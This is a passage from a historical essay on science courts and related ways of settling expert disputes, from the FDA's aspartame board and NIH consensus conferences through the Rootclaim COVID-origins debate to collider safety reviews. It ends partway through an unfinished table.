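- One side always wants the hearing, and somebody has to talk the other side into it. The eager side is the one losing the political fight.

He meant the first lesson more modestly than his critics assumed. He accepted that all discourse involves some evaluation, and wanted to remove only the values that lead supporters and opponents of a policy to different "facts". A value that both sides share can stay in a statement without harm. This is a fair reply to Callen, who thought that facts could not be isolated, but it does not answer Cranor's point about standards of proof. Opposing scientists may share the five-in-100 convention without noticing that it favours one side.

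On the fourth lesson, he cited a writer on patent disputes who argued that a company with a weak patent should avoid an expert arbitrator, who will see exactly how weak it is, and take its chances with an inexperienced judge.

The third lesson led him to what he called a surprising conclusion, that the science court should do without judges. If the disputes that remain are always unanswerable, the judges' report will always say so, and the adversaries can discover that for themselves. He would turn the court into a form of mediation, in which a referee helps two experts write down what they agree and disagree on. He thought this ought to satisfy people who feared an authoritarian court.

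Garfield, the science editor, had also questioned the need for judges in 1987, because he thought ordinary citizens could weigh a technical dispute once scientists had explained both sides. But in *Can a Science Court Settle Controversies Between Scientists* (Garfield, 1989), he favored a science court for accusations of fraud and disputes over priority. His main example was Thereza Imanishi-Kari, an immunologist whose critics said she had altered her laboratory notebooks. The two positions are compatible, since a scientist accused of fraud needs a verdict, and a list of disputed points would neither clear nor convict her. A federal appeals panel later held a long hearing with cross-examination in her case, and in 1996 it cleared her of charges that government investigators had upheld.

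### The aspartame board

None of the trials behind Mazur's conclusion had judges. He does not discuss the FDA's Public Board of Inquiry on aspartame, which did.

Aspartame is a sweetener that a chemist at the drug company G. D. Searle discovered by accident in 1965. The FDA approved it for dry foods in 1974. John Olney, a psychiatrist and brain researcher at Washington University in St Louis, and James Turner, a consumer lawyer, objected. Olney had found that large doses of glutamate and aspartate destroy nerve cells in the brains of infant mice, and the body breaks aspartame down partly into aspartate. They gave up their right to a formal legal hearing in return for an inquiry by a board of scientists, a new procedure that the FDA wanted to try and that would be more like a scientific meeting than a trial. In 1975 the agency suspended its approval because it doubted Searle's animal studies.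 Checking those studies took years, and the board did not hold its hearing until early 1980.

The board had three members. Walle Nauta, a neuroanatomist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), chaired it, and the others were Peter Lampert, a neuropathologist at the University of California, San Diego, and Vernon Young, a nutritional biochemist at MIT. These were not judges from adjacent fields, since brain tumours are a neuropathologist's own subject. The dispute also had three parties: Searle, the objectors and the FDA's own Bureau of Foods. The agency put three questions to the board:

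1. Does eating aspartame, alone or with glutamate, pose a risk of brain damage, mental retardation or hormonal disturbance?
2. May aspartame cause brain tumours in rats?
3. In the light of the answers, should the FDA allow aspartame in food, and on what conditions?

The task force would have struck out the third question because it asks scientists what to do. The second is worded much like the claims that the pro-line experts rejected at Syracuse, since no experiment can entirely rule out the possibility that a substance causes tumours. But the wording suited the law, which requires the maker of a food additive to show with reasonable certainty that it is harmless. The board therefore had to decide whether Searle had done enough to rule out tumours, not whether aspartame caused them.

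In September 1980 the board answered no to the first question. It thought that people would not consume enough aspartame to cause the damage Olney had seen in mice. It also found that the evidence did not rule out the possibility that aspartame caused tumours, and it advised the FDA to withhold approval until more animal studies were done.

Much of the argument about tumours was over which untreated rats to use for comparison. In one two-year study there were 12 brain tumours among about 320 rats that ate aspartame and one among about 120 that did not. If aspartame made no difference, chance would leave the untreated group with one or none of the 13 tumours about nine times in 100, so the result was not statistically significant by the usual standard. But the board also looked at records of untreated rats from other laboratories, which seldom developed such tumours, and by that comparison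 the rate in the treated rats was worrying. In a second study the untreated rats developed brain tumours about as often as the treated ones. This could mean that something was odd about that study, or that these tumours were more common in this strain than the records suggested.

In July 1981 Arthur Hull Hayes, whom the Reagan administration had made FDA commissioner that spring, approved aspartame for dry foods. The board's report was legally an initial decision, which the commissioner could reverse. Hayes disagreed with the board's reading of the rat studies and cited a new Japanese study the board had not seen, which found no increase in brain tumours.

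Mazur's third lesson, that judges are left with unanswerable questions, fits half of this case. On tumours, the board reported that nobody yet knew, as Mazur predicted. On brain damage, it found against Olney on the available evidence, though he did not accept the finding.

The finding on tumours also had a use that Mazur's argument leaves out. When the law puts the burden of proof on one party, "we do not know" decides the case against that party unless somebody overrules it. A mediated list of disputed points would have left Hayes to judge alone whether Searle had met its burden. He still made that judgment himself, but because a board had already ruled the other way, he had to explain publicly and in detail why he thought the board was wrong.

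Hayes's reversal partly follows Kantrowitz's rules. A science court's finding was supposed to stand until new evidence arose. The Japanese study was new evidence, but Hayes's rereading of the older studies was not. If an official may overturn a finding because he interprets the same rat studies differently, the finding has no more authority than an advisory committee's, but if he may not, three scientists have in effect made the decision.

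The fourth lesson does not apply to aspartame, because nobody had to persuade the parties to take part. The objectors had a legal right to a hearing, and Searle could not sell its product until the matter was settled. The FDA used a board of this kind once more, for the injectable contraceptive Depo-Provera. That board reported in 1984 that existing studies were not adequate to show the drug was safe for general use, and the agency did not approve it as a contraceptive until 1992.

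### Panels without advocates at the NIH

In 1977 the director of the NIH, Donald Fredrickson, began a series of "consensus development conferences" that kept the science court's panel of judges but dropped its advocates. According to the historical note *Consensus Development*, Congress was alarmed in 1976 that expensive treatments such as coronary bypass surgery had come into use without adequate study. Jacoby (1993), in *Consensus Development at NIH*, says that Fredrickson modeled the conferences on the science court, and the NIH has described them as following a "court model" with a panel like a jury.

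Each conference took 12 to 15 months to plan. A committee of NIH staff and outside experts wrote questions about whether a treatment was safe and whether it worked, and chose the speakers and the panel. The panel's 10 to 15 members included researchers, practising doctors, statisticians and members of the public, and none was supposed to have taken a side. They listened to the speakers for a day and a half and wrote their statement in private on the second afternoon and evening. On the third morning they read it to the audience, took comments and held a press conference.

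Jacoby, a professor at the American military's medical university, thought that the programme's faults came from the parts of the science court it had left out. Speakers presented their work as they would at any scientific meeting and had no chance to question one another. A 1984 conference on lowering blood cholesterol to prevent heart disease and a 1985 conference on chemotherapy for breast cancer both heard too little from doubters. Panels had to reconcile conflicting data in a few hours, which encouraged them to write down whatever everybody could accept. In 1992 a panel endorsed keyhole surgery for removing the gall bladder if a competent surgeon did it, but gave patients no guidance on finding one when many surgeons were just learning the technique.

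He also objected to who ran the conferences. The NIH chose the topics and the panels with little help from practising doctors or insurers, and tended to pick technologies that interested its own researchers. Because nobody else controlled the evidence, the chair had great influence, and several chairs were doing research on the topic or had already taken a position on it. Some conferences came too late to matter, such as one on CAT scanning in 1981, by which time hospitals had already settled how to use the machines.

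Jacoby is persuasive about credibility but has less to say about accuracy. A conference with one-sided speakers can still reach the right answer. Ten years after the cholesterol conference, a large Scandinavian trial found that lowering cholesterol with a drug reduced deaths among people with heart disease. His best example of a successful conference, on liver transplants in 1983, did not depend on cross-examination either. Both sides had good speakers, the panellists received the evidence well in advance, and Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, was waiting for advice on whether to pay for the operation. Soon after the panel reported, Medicare decided to pay. Jacoby calls this combination an exception. It suggests that a balanced list of speakers and an official who needs an answer may matter more than the right to question witnesses.

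Some of his advice would also have taken the NIH further from the science court. He wanted panels to consider cost, ethics and patients' quality of life, and he complained that a 1984 conference on bone and soft-tissue cancers had avoided discussing how amputation affects patients. Patients need to know this, but Kantrowitz would have said that weighing a limb against a lower chance of recurrence was not a job for scientists. His principle is easier to defend when a legislature makes the choice than when a doctor has to advise a patient.

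### Fact forums and a rule for scientists

The engineer Eric Drexler also took up Kantrowitz's procedure in *Engines of Creation* (1986), his popular book about building machines atom by atom. He called his version "fact forums". The two sides of a technical dispute would state their main claims, a neutral party would help them narrow their differences, and a technical panel would report on what seemed to be known and what remained uncertain. As in the 1976 plan, the forums would not address policy.

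Drexler was interested in technologies that nobody had built yet. Experts cannot test such machines, but they can sometimes say whether a design would break a known physical law. In *Physicists in the 'Age of Diminished Expectations'*, Kantrowitz (1992) applied similar reasoning to predictions of what technology will never do. He argued that such forecasts must depend on "the rigorous application of well-established principles", and that otherwise they show only the limits of the forecaster's imagination. His example was Thomas Malthus, who predicted that hunger would always afflict the English poor because he could not foresee how much food the country would produce.

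In the same article he asked scientists to re-examine how they told the public what they knew and especially what they did not know. A year later Kantrowitz had reduced his answer to the rule that a scientist who speaks on policy must be ready to answer expert adversaries in public. He restated the rule in Kantrowitz (1995), *The Separation of Facts and Values*. The scientific community would enforce it as a norm, just as it already expects scientists to publish their methods.

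The rule needs no panel and no verdict, so Kantrowitz had moved partly towards Mazur's view that the judges were dispensable, although he still thought the country needed an institution to separate scientific knowledge from what the country wants. The rule also addresses the fourth lesson, at least in principle. Under it, the pro-line experts who testified in New York and then declined to meet Marino would have broken a professional obligation. Kantrowitz does not say what would happen to them. A scientist can lose his reputation for faking data because colleagues agree on what counts as faking, but they would find it harder to agree on whether he had refused a serious critic or ignored a crank.

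Kantrowitz had strong views about which facts people were misstating. He argued that people test their hopes by trying things, while fears lead to restrictions that prevent testing, so untested fears pile up. The aspartame case is a counterexample, since the objectors' fears kept the product off the market and led to more testing. He answered the federal review's doubts that anyone could separate science from policy by saying that "you can better separate facts and values if you try".

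The same article unintentionally shows why he wanted the rule. To illustrate the mixing of facts and values, Kantrowitz quoted the climate scientist Stephen Schneider, at second hand, as saying that each scientist must find the right balance "between being effective and being honest". The quotation omits Schneider's next sentence in the original interview, in which he hoped this meant being both. An expert adversary would probably have asked Kantrowitz about the omission.

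## Redesigned science courts and judged debates, 1990–2026

Kantrowitz's 1995 rule relied on scientists' reputations to make them answer their critics. Robin Hanson, who later became an economist, had already proposed relying on money instead. In 1990 he was a visiting researcher at the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded.

### Betting on scientific claims

Hanson (1990), in *Could Gambling Save Science*, complained that universities reward academics more for telling a good story than for being right. He mentioned science courts as an earlier attempt at reform and proposed a betting market he called "idea futures".

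Someone writes a precise claim, and a judging organisation agrees to rule on it at a later date. A bank takes $10 and issues two coupons, one worth $10 if the claim is true and the other worth $10 if it is false. The bank takes no risk, because it will pay out $10 either way. People trade the coupons, and if the "true" coupon sells for $3.20, the price implies a 32 per cent chance that the claim is true. The judges rule in percentages, so a verdict 98 per cent in favour would make the "true" coupon worth $9.80.

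Anyone with money can take part in the argument, and judges rule only at the end. Hanson hoped that they would seldom be needed. Their fee comes out of the value of the coupons, which gives traders a reason to sell before the ruling. If the market holds too little money to cover the fee, that money is gambled. Suppose the coupons are worth $10 in total, the judges may take at most a tenth, and a ruling costs $5. The $10 is staked on a one-in-five chance of $50. If the bet wins, a tenth of the $50 pays the judges. If it loses, the coupons are worthless and no ruling is needed.

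Hanson's market avoids the objection that a hearing with equal time makes experts look evenly divided, because traders have no reason to price a claim at 50 per cent when nearly all the studies point one way. It is also better for dissenters than a verdict with presumptive validity would be. Hanson's example was Alfred Wegener. Geologists dismissed his theory of continental drift for decades, but Wegener could have offered to bet on it at odds that implied a 20 per cent chance that he was right. His opponents would have had to accept that figure or risk money to push it down, and he or his children could have sold the coupons at a profit once opinion changed.

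A rich company might try to move the market price to the level it wanted by trading heavily. Hanson thought this would be expensive because other traders, including the company's own employees, would bet against it once they suspected a bluff. His argument depends on there being enough informed traders with enough money, and he acknowledged that markets on obscure questions might have few such traders.

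He also relied on scientific opinion to converge eventually, since otherwise no judge could settle the bets. He thought it usually did, but wanted historians to check by following up a random sample of old controversies. The market would work poorly for risks like Weinberg's reactor accident, which had an estimated probability of one in ten million a year. Decades without an accident would be almost as consistent with a probability of one in ten thousand.

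The market works better on questions that somebody will soon answer. Marginal Revolution's *Gambling Can Save Science!* (2015) described a trial in which economists at the Stockholm School of Economics had people trade on which psychology findings would fail when other researchers repeated the experiments. The economist Anna Dreber and her colleagues reported that the final prices correctly predicted the outcome for 29 of 41 studies. Replications settled those bets, but were generally unavailable for the disputes that interested Kantrowitz.

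### Scientists in the federal courts

American judges could also get a neutral opinion by appointing their own experts, as the rules of evidence allowed. In 1996 Sam Pointer, a federal judge in Alabama, did this in the federal lawsuits over silicone breast implants, which he was handling together before trial. Thousands of women blamed their implants for diseases of the immune system and connective tissue, such as lupus.

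He appointed four scientists: the immunologist Betty Diamond, the epidemiologist Barbara Hulka, the toxicologist Nancy Kerkvliet and the rheumatologist Peter Tugwell. They knew the relevant sciences but had not taken sides on implants, which is roughly what the 1976 task force meant by judges from adjacent fields. The two sides' lawyers submitted studies and expert testimony, and could later question the panel members under oath. In late 1998, after about two years, the panel reported that the evidence did not show that implants caused these diseases.

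The panel was an imperfect answer to Talbott's objection that nobody could be both competent and uncommitted. The women's lawyers discovered that Tugwell, while serving on it, had dealings with Bristol-Myers Squibb, whose subsidiary had made implants. Pointer found no actual bias and let the report stand. Under the task force's design, the case managers would have questioned Tugwell about such ties beforehand, but they would have missed any that arose during the two years of work.

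The panel's report made the remaining implant claims much harder to win, and an Institute of Medicine committee reached a similar conclusion in 1999. But manufacturers had already committed most of the money. Dow Corning, the largest, had filed for bankruptcy in 1995 and agreed to a settlement of about $3.2 billion months before the panel reported. The litigation had run for years before anyone asked neutral scientists whether implants caused the diseases at issue. The panel's finding covered only those diseases, and not the rare lymphoma that the FDA reported in 2011 as possibly linked to implants.

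Jurs, the law professor, proposed a permanent federal Court of Scientific Jurisdiction in Washington for such cases. Its judges would have training or experience in science or engineering, and each would hear cases in or near their own field. Since 1993 the Supreme Court had required federal judges to screen expert testimony for reliability, but surveys had found that many of them did not properly understand ideas such as error rates.

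The parties' lawyers and experts would argue as in any federal court. The judge would rule on which scientific evidence was sound enough to use, in an opinion divided into sections much like those of the task force's report. But the Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in most federal suits for damages, so the jury would still decide who won. Jurs accepted Justice Stephen Breyer's view that this would sometimes produce a scientifically wrong result.

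Jurs meant the permanent bench to answer the complaint that temporary panels were accountable to nobody. An appeals court could correct the judges' legal errors, and scientists could criticise their published reasoning. The court would also have avoided the refusals to attend that defeated the governor of Minnesota, since a defendant in a lawsuit cannot decline to attend.

Choosing the cases was harder. The court needed enough of them for its judges to develop expertise, but not so many that it was overwhelmed. Jurs preferred cases involving novel science that was likely to come up again in other courts. He also wanted the judges to use their own knowledge, so that they did not depend only on what partisan experts chose to present. This would help when both sides had missed an important study, but advocates could not cross-examine a judge as they could a witness. Because the court would deal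 with lawsuits, it could decide whether the evidence that a chemical had injured a plaintiff was sound, but an agency setting a limit for the chemical could not bring its question there.

### A jury of citizens

The political scientist Zeynep Pamuk argued for a science court that would keep Kantrowitz's advocates but not his judges. In her book *Politics and Expertise* and in an Undark interview, *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts*, she rejected his strict division between facts and values and called a panel of only scientists elitist.

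In her version, scientists would argue for two competing policies, such as a strict or a looser lockdown during the COVID-19 pandemic. They would question each other in public to bring out the evidence and its uncertainties. A randomly chosen jury of citizens, bringing their own political beliefs, would then recommend one of the policies.

This answers Callen's and Casper's objection, because nobody has to separate the facts from the rest of the decision. It also answers Commoner's charge of authoritarianism, since scientists no longer rule on anything. The Minnesota farmers could have argued about whether the power line was needed and whose land it should cross. They might still have lost, because most randomly chosen Minnesotans would have used electricity without having a tower on their own land.

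The drawback is that the jury's answer reveals little about the facts. If the jury chose the looser lockdown, nobody could tell whether jurors thought strict lockdowns saved few lives, or saved many but were not worth the burden. An official could act on the recommendation but would not know whether new evidence a month later undermined the jury's reasons. Jurors could write down their reasons, but they would then partly return to separating facts from values.

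Pamuk accepted that jurors would need more scientific literacy than most people have, though not a doctorate. She answered the worry that public disagreement would make people distrust science by arguing that it also shows them the limits of the disagreement. In early 2020 American officials uniformly told the public not to wear masks, then had to reverse themselves. She thought an open argument about the uncertain evidence would have done less damage. People listening to it would also have noticed that no scientist was calling vaccines useless.

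That last benefit depends on who chooses the scientists. An organiser who wanted to make a fringe position look respectable could appoint someone to defend it, and jurors hearing one speaker on each side could not tell how many scientists agreed with each.

### Red teams on climate science

In April 2017 the physicist Steven Koonin, a former official in President Obama's Energy Department, proposed in the *Wall Street Journal* that climate science undergo a "red team" exercise, named after the team that plays the enemy in military planning. A red team would write a critique of a published climate assessment, a blue team would rebut it, and they would exchange documents until they had little to add. A commission would moderate and hold hearings to highlight where the teams agreed and disagreed. Like Mazur's later version of the science court, the exercise would have a referee but no verdict.

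Scott Pruitt, the head of the EPA under President Trump, took up the idea and talked about televising the debate. Many climate scientists objected that the assessments had already been through extensive review, and that two equal teams would suggest that the profession was evenly split. The White House stopped Pruitt's plan. In 2019 it also dropped a proposed panel promoted by William Happer, a physicist on the National Security Council staff who thought extra carbon dioxide was beneficial.

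In 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, himself chose five researchers to review climate science: Koonin, John Christy, Judith Curry, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer, all known for disputing parts of the mainstream view. The Energy Department published their draft report on 29 July. They argued that warming from carbon dioxide appeared to do less economic damage than commonly believed, and that aggressive emissions cuts might do more harm than good. The task force's judges would have struck out the second claim, or at least made the researchers say what they counted as harm. On the same day the EPA, citing the draft, proposed to withdraw its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, the legal basis for its limits on vehicle emissions.

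The department invited public comments, and Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp organised a reply of over 400 pages from more than 85 scientists. In September the National Academies published their own review, which found the evidence of harm beyond scientific dispute. By then Wright had dissolved the group.

Two advocacy groups, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, had sued in August under the open-meetings law at issue in the 1997 National Academy of Sciences case, which also requires advisory committees to have a balanced membership. In January 2026 federal judge William Young ruled that the department had broken that law. When the EPA completed the withdrawal the next month, it relied on its reading of the Clean Air Act rather than on the five researchers' report.

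Koonin's 2017 proposal had two teams and a moderator. In 2025 an official with a known position chose a team of five authors, and the other team consisted of volunteers who had about a month to answer. Nobody could veto a member or require the five authors to reply point by point, and no neutral scientist ruled on the exchange. A judge ruled only on how the official's team had been set up. A red team can find real errors in an assessment, and its members' views do not make their criticisms wrong. But readers without training in climate science had two long documents and no help in choosing between them, a situation Kantrowitz had complained about in 1967.

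### The Rootclaim debate

A private bet came closer to the task force's procedure. Saar Wilf, an Israeli entrepreneur, runs Rootclaim, a project that estimates the probability of disputed claims by assigning a number to each piece of evidence. He offered to bet $100,000 on any of Rootclaim's conclusions, including that the COVID-19 virus had leaked from a laboratory in Wuhan. Peter Miller, a programmer who had studied the subject as a hobby, took the bet and argued that the virus had passed from animals to people at the city's Huanan seafood market.

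The fullest account is Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, who was paid $1,000 to hold the stakes. Each man put up $100,000. They agreed on two judges and together paid each one $5,000 for roughly 100 hours of work. Will van Treuren had a background in bacteriology and immunology, and Eric Stansifer was a mathematician who had worked on viruses. Neither specialized in the origin of COVID-19. The debate took about 15 hours over three sessions, and both the judges and the debaters could ask questions. Yuri Deigin, a biotechnology entrepreneur, replaced Wilf for the session on genetics.

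Wilf's side relied heavily on two facts. Wuhan has one of the world's leading coronavirus laboratories, and the virus has a furin cleavage site, which helps it enter human cells and is absent from its known close relatives. Two years before the pandemic, scientists from the laboratory had joined a grant proposal to add such sites to viruses. Miller relied on the location of the early cases. The first five confirmed patients were vendors at the market, and half of the first 40 had some connection with it.

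Questioning was most useful for testing specific claims. Wilf mentioned a patient with no link to the market who had apparently fallen ill on 8 December 2019, before any vendor there did. Miller answered that the man went to hospital that day for a dental problem and caught the virus there about a week later. Wilf replied that this account came from an anonymous interview, and that somebody outside the market must still have infected the man. Miller also pointed out that investigators had later tested samples from the 92 suspected cases from earlier that autumn and found no COVID-19.

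Both judges decided for Miller. Alexander raised his estimate of the probability of an animal origin from about 50 to 90 per cent. Wilf did not change his mind, and by the end Rootclaim had raised its estimate of the probability of a laboratory leak.

Wilf attributed his loss partly to Miller's skill as a debater, the problem Mazur had feared in 1973. Miller had an extraordinary memory and a prepared slide for almost every challenge, and Wilf said in his closing argument that Miller probably knew more about the subject than anyone in the world. Wilf wanted future debates to be held in writing. A judge can reasonably put more trust in an advocate who knows the evidence better, but a less fluent advocate with the same evidence might have lost.

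The two votes are also weaker evidence than votes from two separate hearings would be. Miller had estimated that each judge had a 20 per cent chance of siding with Wilf, and so put his chance of losing both votes at 4 per cent. That calculation treats the judges as independent, but they had watched the same debate, and a persuasive mistake could have misled both. His real risk of losing both votes lay somewhere between 4 and 20 per cent.

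Money gave both men a reason to take part, which solved the problem of unwilling opponents that Mazur had found in his trials. Choosing judges could still be difficult. A year after Wilf had accepted a similar bet with Steve Kirsch, a wealthy opponent of vaccines, they were still arguing about who should judge it. Alexander thought that such debates need a topic on which many intelligent people are undecided. If the topic were whether the Earth is flat, he thought, anyone competent to judge would already have an opinion, and anyone without one would be too strange to trust.

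The debate also shows a limit of Hanson's markets. Bettors on the website Manifold at first gave Wilf a 70 per cent chance of winning, but later clearly expected Miller to win. The price in a separate market on whether the virus had really leaked fell only from about 70 to 60 per cent. Some bettors may have thought that Miller was merely the better debater, and many had probably not watched. But nobody knows when, if ever, the second market will be settled, so its traders had little prospect of being paid for a correct bet.

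### From a verdict to a probability

Both judges added a calculation to their written decisions. It starts with the odds between two explanations and multiplies them by a Bayes factor for each piece of evidence. The factor is the probability of seeing that evidence if one explanation is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. Alexander put the calculations of both debaters, both judges, himself and another viewer, Daniel Filan, into a common format.

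The starting odds in the table compare how often a laboratory like Wuhan's would cause a pandemic with how often a natural pandemic would begin in that city. The next column gives the factor for the first known cases being at the market. The last column shows the result if everyone used Wilf's market factor and changed nothing else.

| | Starting odds | Market factor | Final odds | Final odds with Wilf's market factor |
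|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller | 4 to 1, laboratory | 4,000 to 1, animals | 5 × 10²⁰ to 1, animals | 2 × 10¹⁷ to 1, animals |
| Stansifer (judge) | 128 to 1, laboratory | 2,000 to 1, animals | 1,300 to 1, animals | 1.3 to 1, animals |
| Van Treuren (judge) | 165 to 1, laboratory | 1,000 to 1, animals | 285 to 1, animals | 1.8 to 1, laboratory |
| Filan | 5 to 1, laboratory | 333 to 1, animals | 25 to 1, animals | 7 to 1, laboratory |
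| Alexander | 16 to 1, laboratory | 500 to 1, animals | 17 to 1, animals | 15 to 1, laboratory |
| Wilf | 80 to 1, laboratory | 2 to 1, animals | 533 to 1, laboratory | 533 to 1, laboratory |

The six final estimates span 23 orders of magnitude, mostly because of Miller's, which multiplied a long series of small probabilities for the steps a laboratory would have had to take. Multiplying them is valid only if each is the probability of that step given the earlier ones. A scientist who makes one odd choice in designing a virus is more likely to make another, so two choices with probabilities of 1 in 10 and 1 in 20 may together be much more likely than 1 in 200. Alexander wrote in a follow-up post on Astral Codex Ten, *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate*, that Miller had convinced him the extreme odds were "100% trolling". Without Miller's estimate, the highest and lowest still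 differ by a factor of about 700,000.

Most of the serious disagreement is over how much weight to give the market evidence. With Wilf's factor for it, Stansifer's odds would be close to even and the other three neutral calculations would favour the laboratory. Wilf's own estimate would move to about 2 to 1 for animals with Stansifer's factor. Both judges started with odds more favourable to a leak than Wilf's.

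Miller based his factor on the fact that about one in 10,000 residents of Wuhan was a vendor at the market, so an outbreak that began elsewhere was very unlikely to surface there first. Wilf replied that a crowded indoor market with daily regulars was a more likely place than that figure implied, and that later Chinese outbreaks had also started in markets. He put the chance of the first cluster appearing there at 1 per cent or more after a leak, and below 3 per cent if the virus came from animals, because it could have crossed to people in many other places. On those estimates, the cluster's location would be weak evidence for either origin. Miller answered that imported frozen food had caused the later outbreaks, and that the virus had spread through the Huanan market no faster than elsewhere.

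No dataset gives the right number, because nobody has observed many lab leaks in Wuhan to see where the first patients appeared. The judges had to decide which rough comparison was better, and a reasonable person could choose any figure between these two.

Wilf also complained about how the judges had treated extreme figures. He thought that anyone who reaches odds of 10,000 to 1 should allow for a mistake in their reasoning. A DNA test, for example, may have a one-in-a-billion chance of matching an innocent person, but laboratories mix up samples far more often than that. He had therefore claimed only 20 to 1 for the furin cleavage site, though he said he could have argued for a million to one. In Wilf (2024), *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results*, he wrote that the judges' result was "some average" of a cautious set of numbers and an extreme one.

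On the market, the judges' factors are close to Miller's and far from an average. On the furin site, they used 20 and 25, almost exactly what Wilf had asked for. Wilf's complaint is therefore better put as an objection to combining a cautious figure from one side with an incautious one from the other. The effect can be large. If Stansifer had used a million for the furin site, his final odds would have been 38 to 1 for the laboratory.

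But a general rule of caution does not fix this. Alexander imagined 100 separate ways the sun might fail to rise tomorrow. Someone who cautiously gave each a 1 per cent chance would conclude that the sun had only about a 37 per cent chance of rising. How far to discount a number depends on how well people understand the subject, and the debaters disagreed about that too.

Neither judge relied on his own calculation of the odds. Stansifer wrote 30,000 words of reasoning before calculating any, and doubted that the method was appropriate. Van Treuren thought that such methods "maximize legibility, not objectivity", because people choose the numbers by intuition. The task force wanted its judges to give probabilities, which makes sense for tumours in rats, where the probabilities come from counting. For the origin of a single pandemic, a probability mostly reflects the judge's opinion, though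 writing out the calculation shows which step that opinion depends on. A science court could have published the dispute over the market factor as the main unresolved question, which would have been more useful than any of the final odds.

Later calculations have not converged. *What do I think of this Bayesian analysis* (2025), a post on a statistics blog, discussed a paper by the economist Andrew Levin that gave odds of 14,900 to 1 in favour of a laboratory leak. One of the four factors Levin multiplied, for the pattern of cases among the market's vendors, was 12 to 1 in favour of a leak. The judges had thought that the first cases at the market favoured an animal origin by 1,000 to 1 or more. Asked what he made of the paper, the blogger answered "I don't know" and said the hard part was estimating how probable the evidence would be under each explanation. Weissman (2026) still argued that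 the virus had been circulating in Wuhan before the market's first known cases, a claim the debaters had disputed in their first session.

Alexander suggested that Wilf stop debating and train five other people in his method, then see whether they independently reached the same answers to hard questions. Mazur had proposed much the same test for the science court in 1973.

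## Collider disasters as a test of the procedure, 1999–2010

The Rootclaim judges had to explain a past event, but the collider disputes were about a possible future one. In July 1999 the *Sunday Times* of London ran the headline "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth" about a particle collider that Brookhaven National Laboratory, on Long Island, was about to switch on. Brookhaven replied that there was "no chance" of a disaster, according to Physics World's *Newspaper heightens collider fears* (1999). The argument that followed, and a later one about a bigger collider near Geneva, met most of the conditions for a science court. In both, experts disputed a question of fact, and a public body had to decide whether to go ahead. But the feared harm was the death of everybody, so even a very small chance that the judges were wrong would have mattered.

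### Strangelets and black holes

Brookhaven's Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) collides two beams of gold nuclei moving in opposite directions. Physicists hoped to recreate, for an instant, the hot soup of quarks that filled the early universe. They planned about 20 billion collisions a year for ten years.

People worried that a collision might make a black hole, tip empty space into a lower-energy state, or make a strangelet. Most of the argument about RHIC concerned the strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that contains the two kinds of quark found in protons and neutrons plus a third, heavier kind. Some physicists thought large lumps of this strange matter might be more stable than ordinary nuclei.

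Francesco Calogero, a theoretical physicist in Rome and a former head of the Pugwash disarmament conferences, explained how a strangelet might destroy the planet. His paper, Calogero (2001), *Might a laboratory experiment destroy planet Earth?*, first appeared in a journal in 2000. Ordinary nuclei all have a positive charge, so they repel each other. A strangelet with a negative charge would attract the nearest nucleus, absorb it and throw off the extra positive charge, leaving it larger and ready to absorb another. Eventually the whole Earth would become a ball about 100 metres in radius.

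For this to happen, strangelets would have to exist, last long enough, carry a negative charge and come out of a collision intact. Theory suggested that each of these was unlikely. The third quark is heavier than the others, so a strangelet should contain fewer quarks of that kind, which would make its charge positive. A violent collision is also unlikely to assemble a lump of several hundred particles. But nobody could reliably calculate how such a lump would behave.

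Black holes became the main worry with the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which the European laboratory CERN built near Geneva. The law professor Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, traced how the safety argument changed:

- In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole.
- In 2001 two teams showed that the LHC might, if space has hidden extra dimensions.
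- In 2003 a CERN group said that any such black hole would evaporate at once by Hawking radiation, a process that physicists expect but have never observed.
- In 2004 a pioneer of the theory of evaporation questioned it, and CERN stopped relying on it.
- In 2008 the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano argued from astronomy that even black holes that did not evaporate would be harmless.

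Johnson thought the pattern could suggest that the researchers had been working towards a fixed answer. John Ellis, a CERN physicist who worked on one of the reports, told an interviewer in 2010 that the reviews had no scientific motivation and were a "foregone conclusion". The changes show that the experts had twice been too confident in a particular argument. They do not show that the LHC was dangerous, because a physicist who is certain of a result may still look for a better proof when the old one fails.

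### What the Moon could prove

Brookhaven's director asked four physicists to review the dangers. Wit Busza, Robert Jaffe, Jack Sandweiss and Frank Wilczek concluded in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* that "compelling arguments based on well-established physical laws" ruled them all out. Busza was leading one of the experiments planned for RHIC. Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz, who had links to CERN, found RHIC safe "beyond reasonable doubt" in a separate assessment, *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*

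Both groups supported their theory with an argument from cosmic rays, the fast particles from space. Cosmic rays have struck the Moon for billions of years, some of them at energies comparable to RHIC's. If such collisions often made dangerous strangelets, they would have destroyed the Moon long ago.

Dar and his colleagues found a gap in this argument. When a cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, the debris flies on at great speed, and a strangelet might break up before it stopped. At RHIC the two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could come out almost at rest. They turned instead to collisions between cosmic rays in open space. Slow strangelets made there would end up inside newly forming stars and blow them up, but astronomers see only about five supernovae in our galaxy in a thousand years. From this they calculated that the chance of disaster was below 1 in 500 million for each year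 RHIC ran.

That argument also had a gap. A strangelet that lasted a few years before decaying would disappear in space long before it reached a star, but would have time to destroy the Earth if it formed at Brookhaven. Busza and his colleagues acknowledged the point in a revised report in May 2000. They thanked Walter Wagner, who later went to court to stop the LHC, and Adrian Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, for corresponding with them on the subject.

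*Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (Kent, 2000) listed eight assumptions on which the two arguments depended. The simplest was that collisions involving iron are as likely to make strangelets as collisions of gold with gold. The argument based on the Moon needs this assumption because the Moon's surface has a good deal of iron but hardly any nuclei as heavy as gold.

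The next table gives the limits each argument set on the chance of disaster over ten years, using the revised report's figures for the Moon. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), Kent multiplied two of these limits by a world population of six billion, and the last column does the same for the others.

| Evidence | Assumption | Chance of disaster is below | Expected deaths are below |
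|---|---|---|---|
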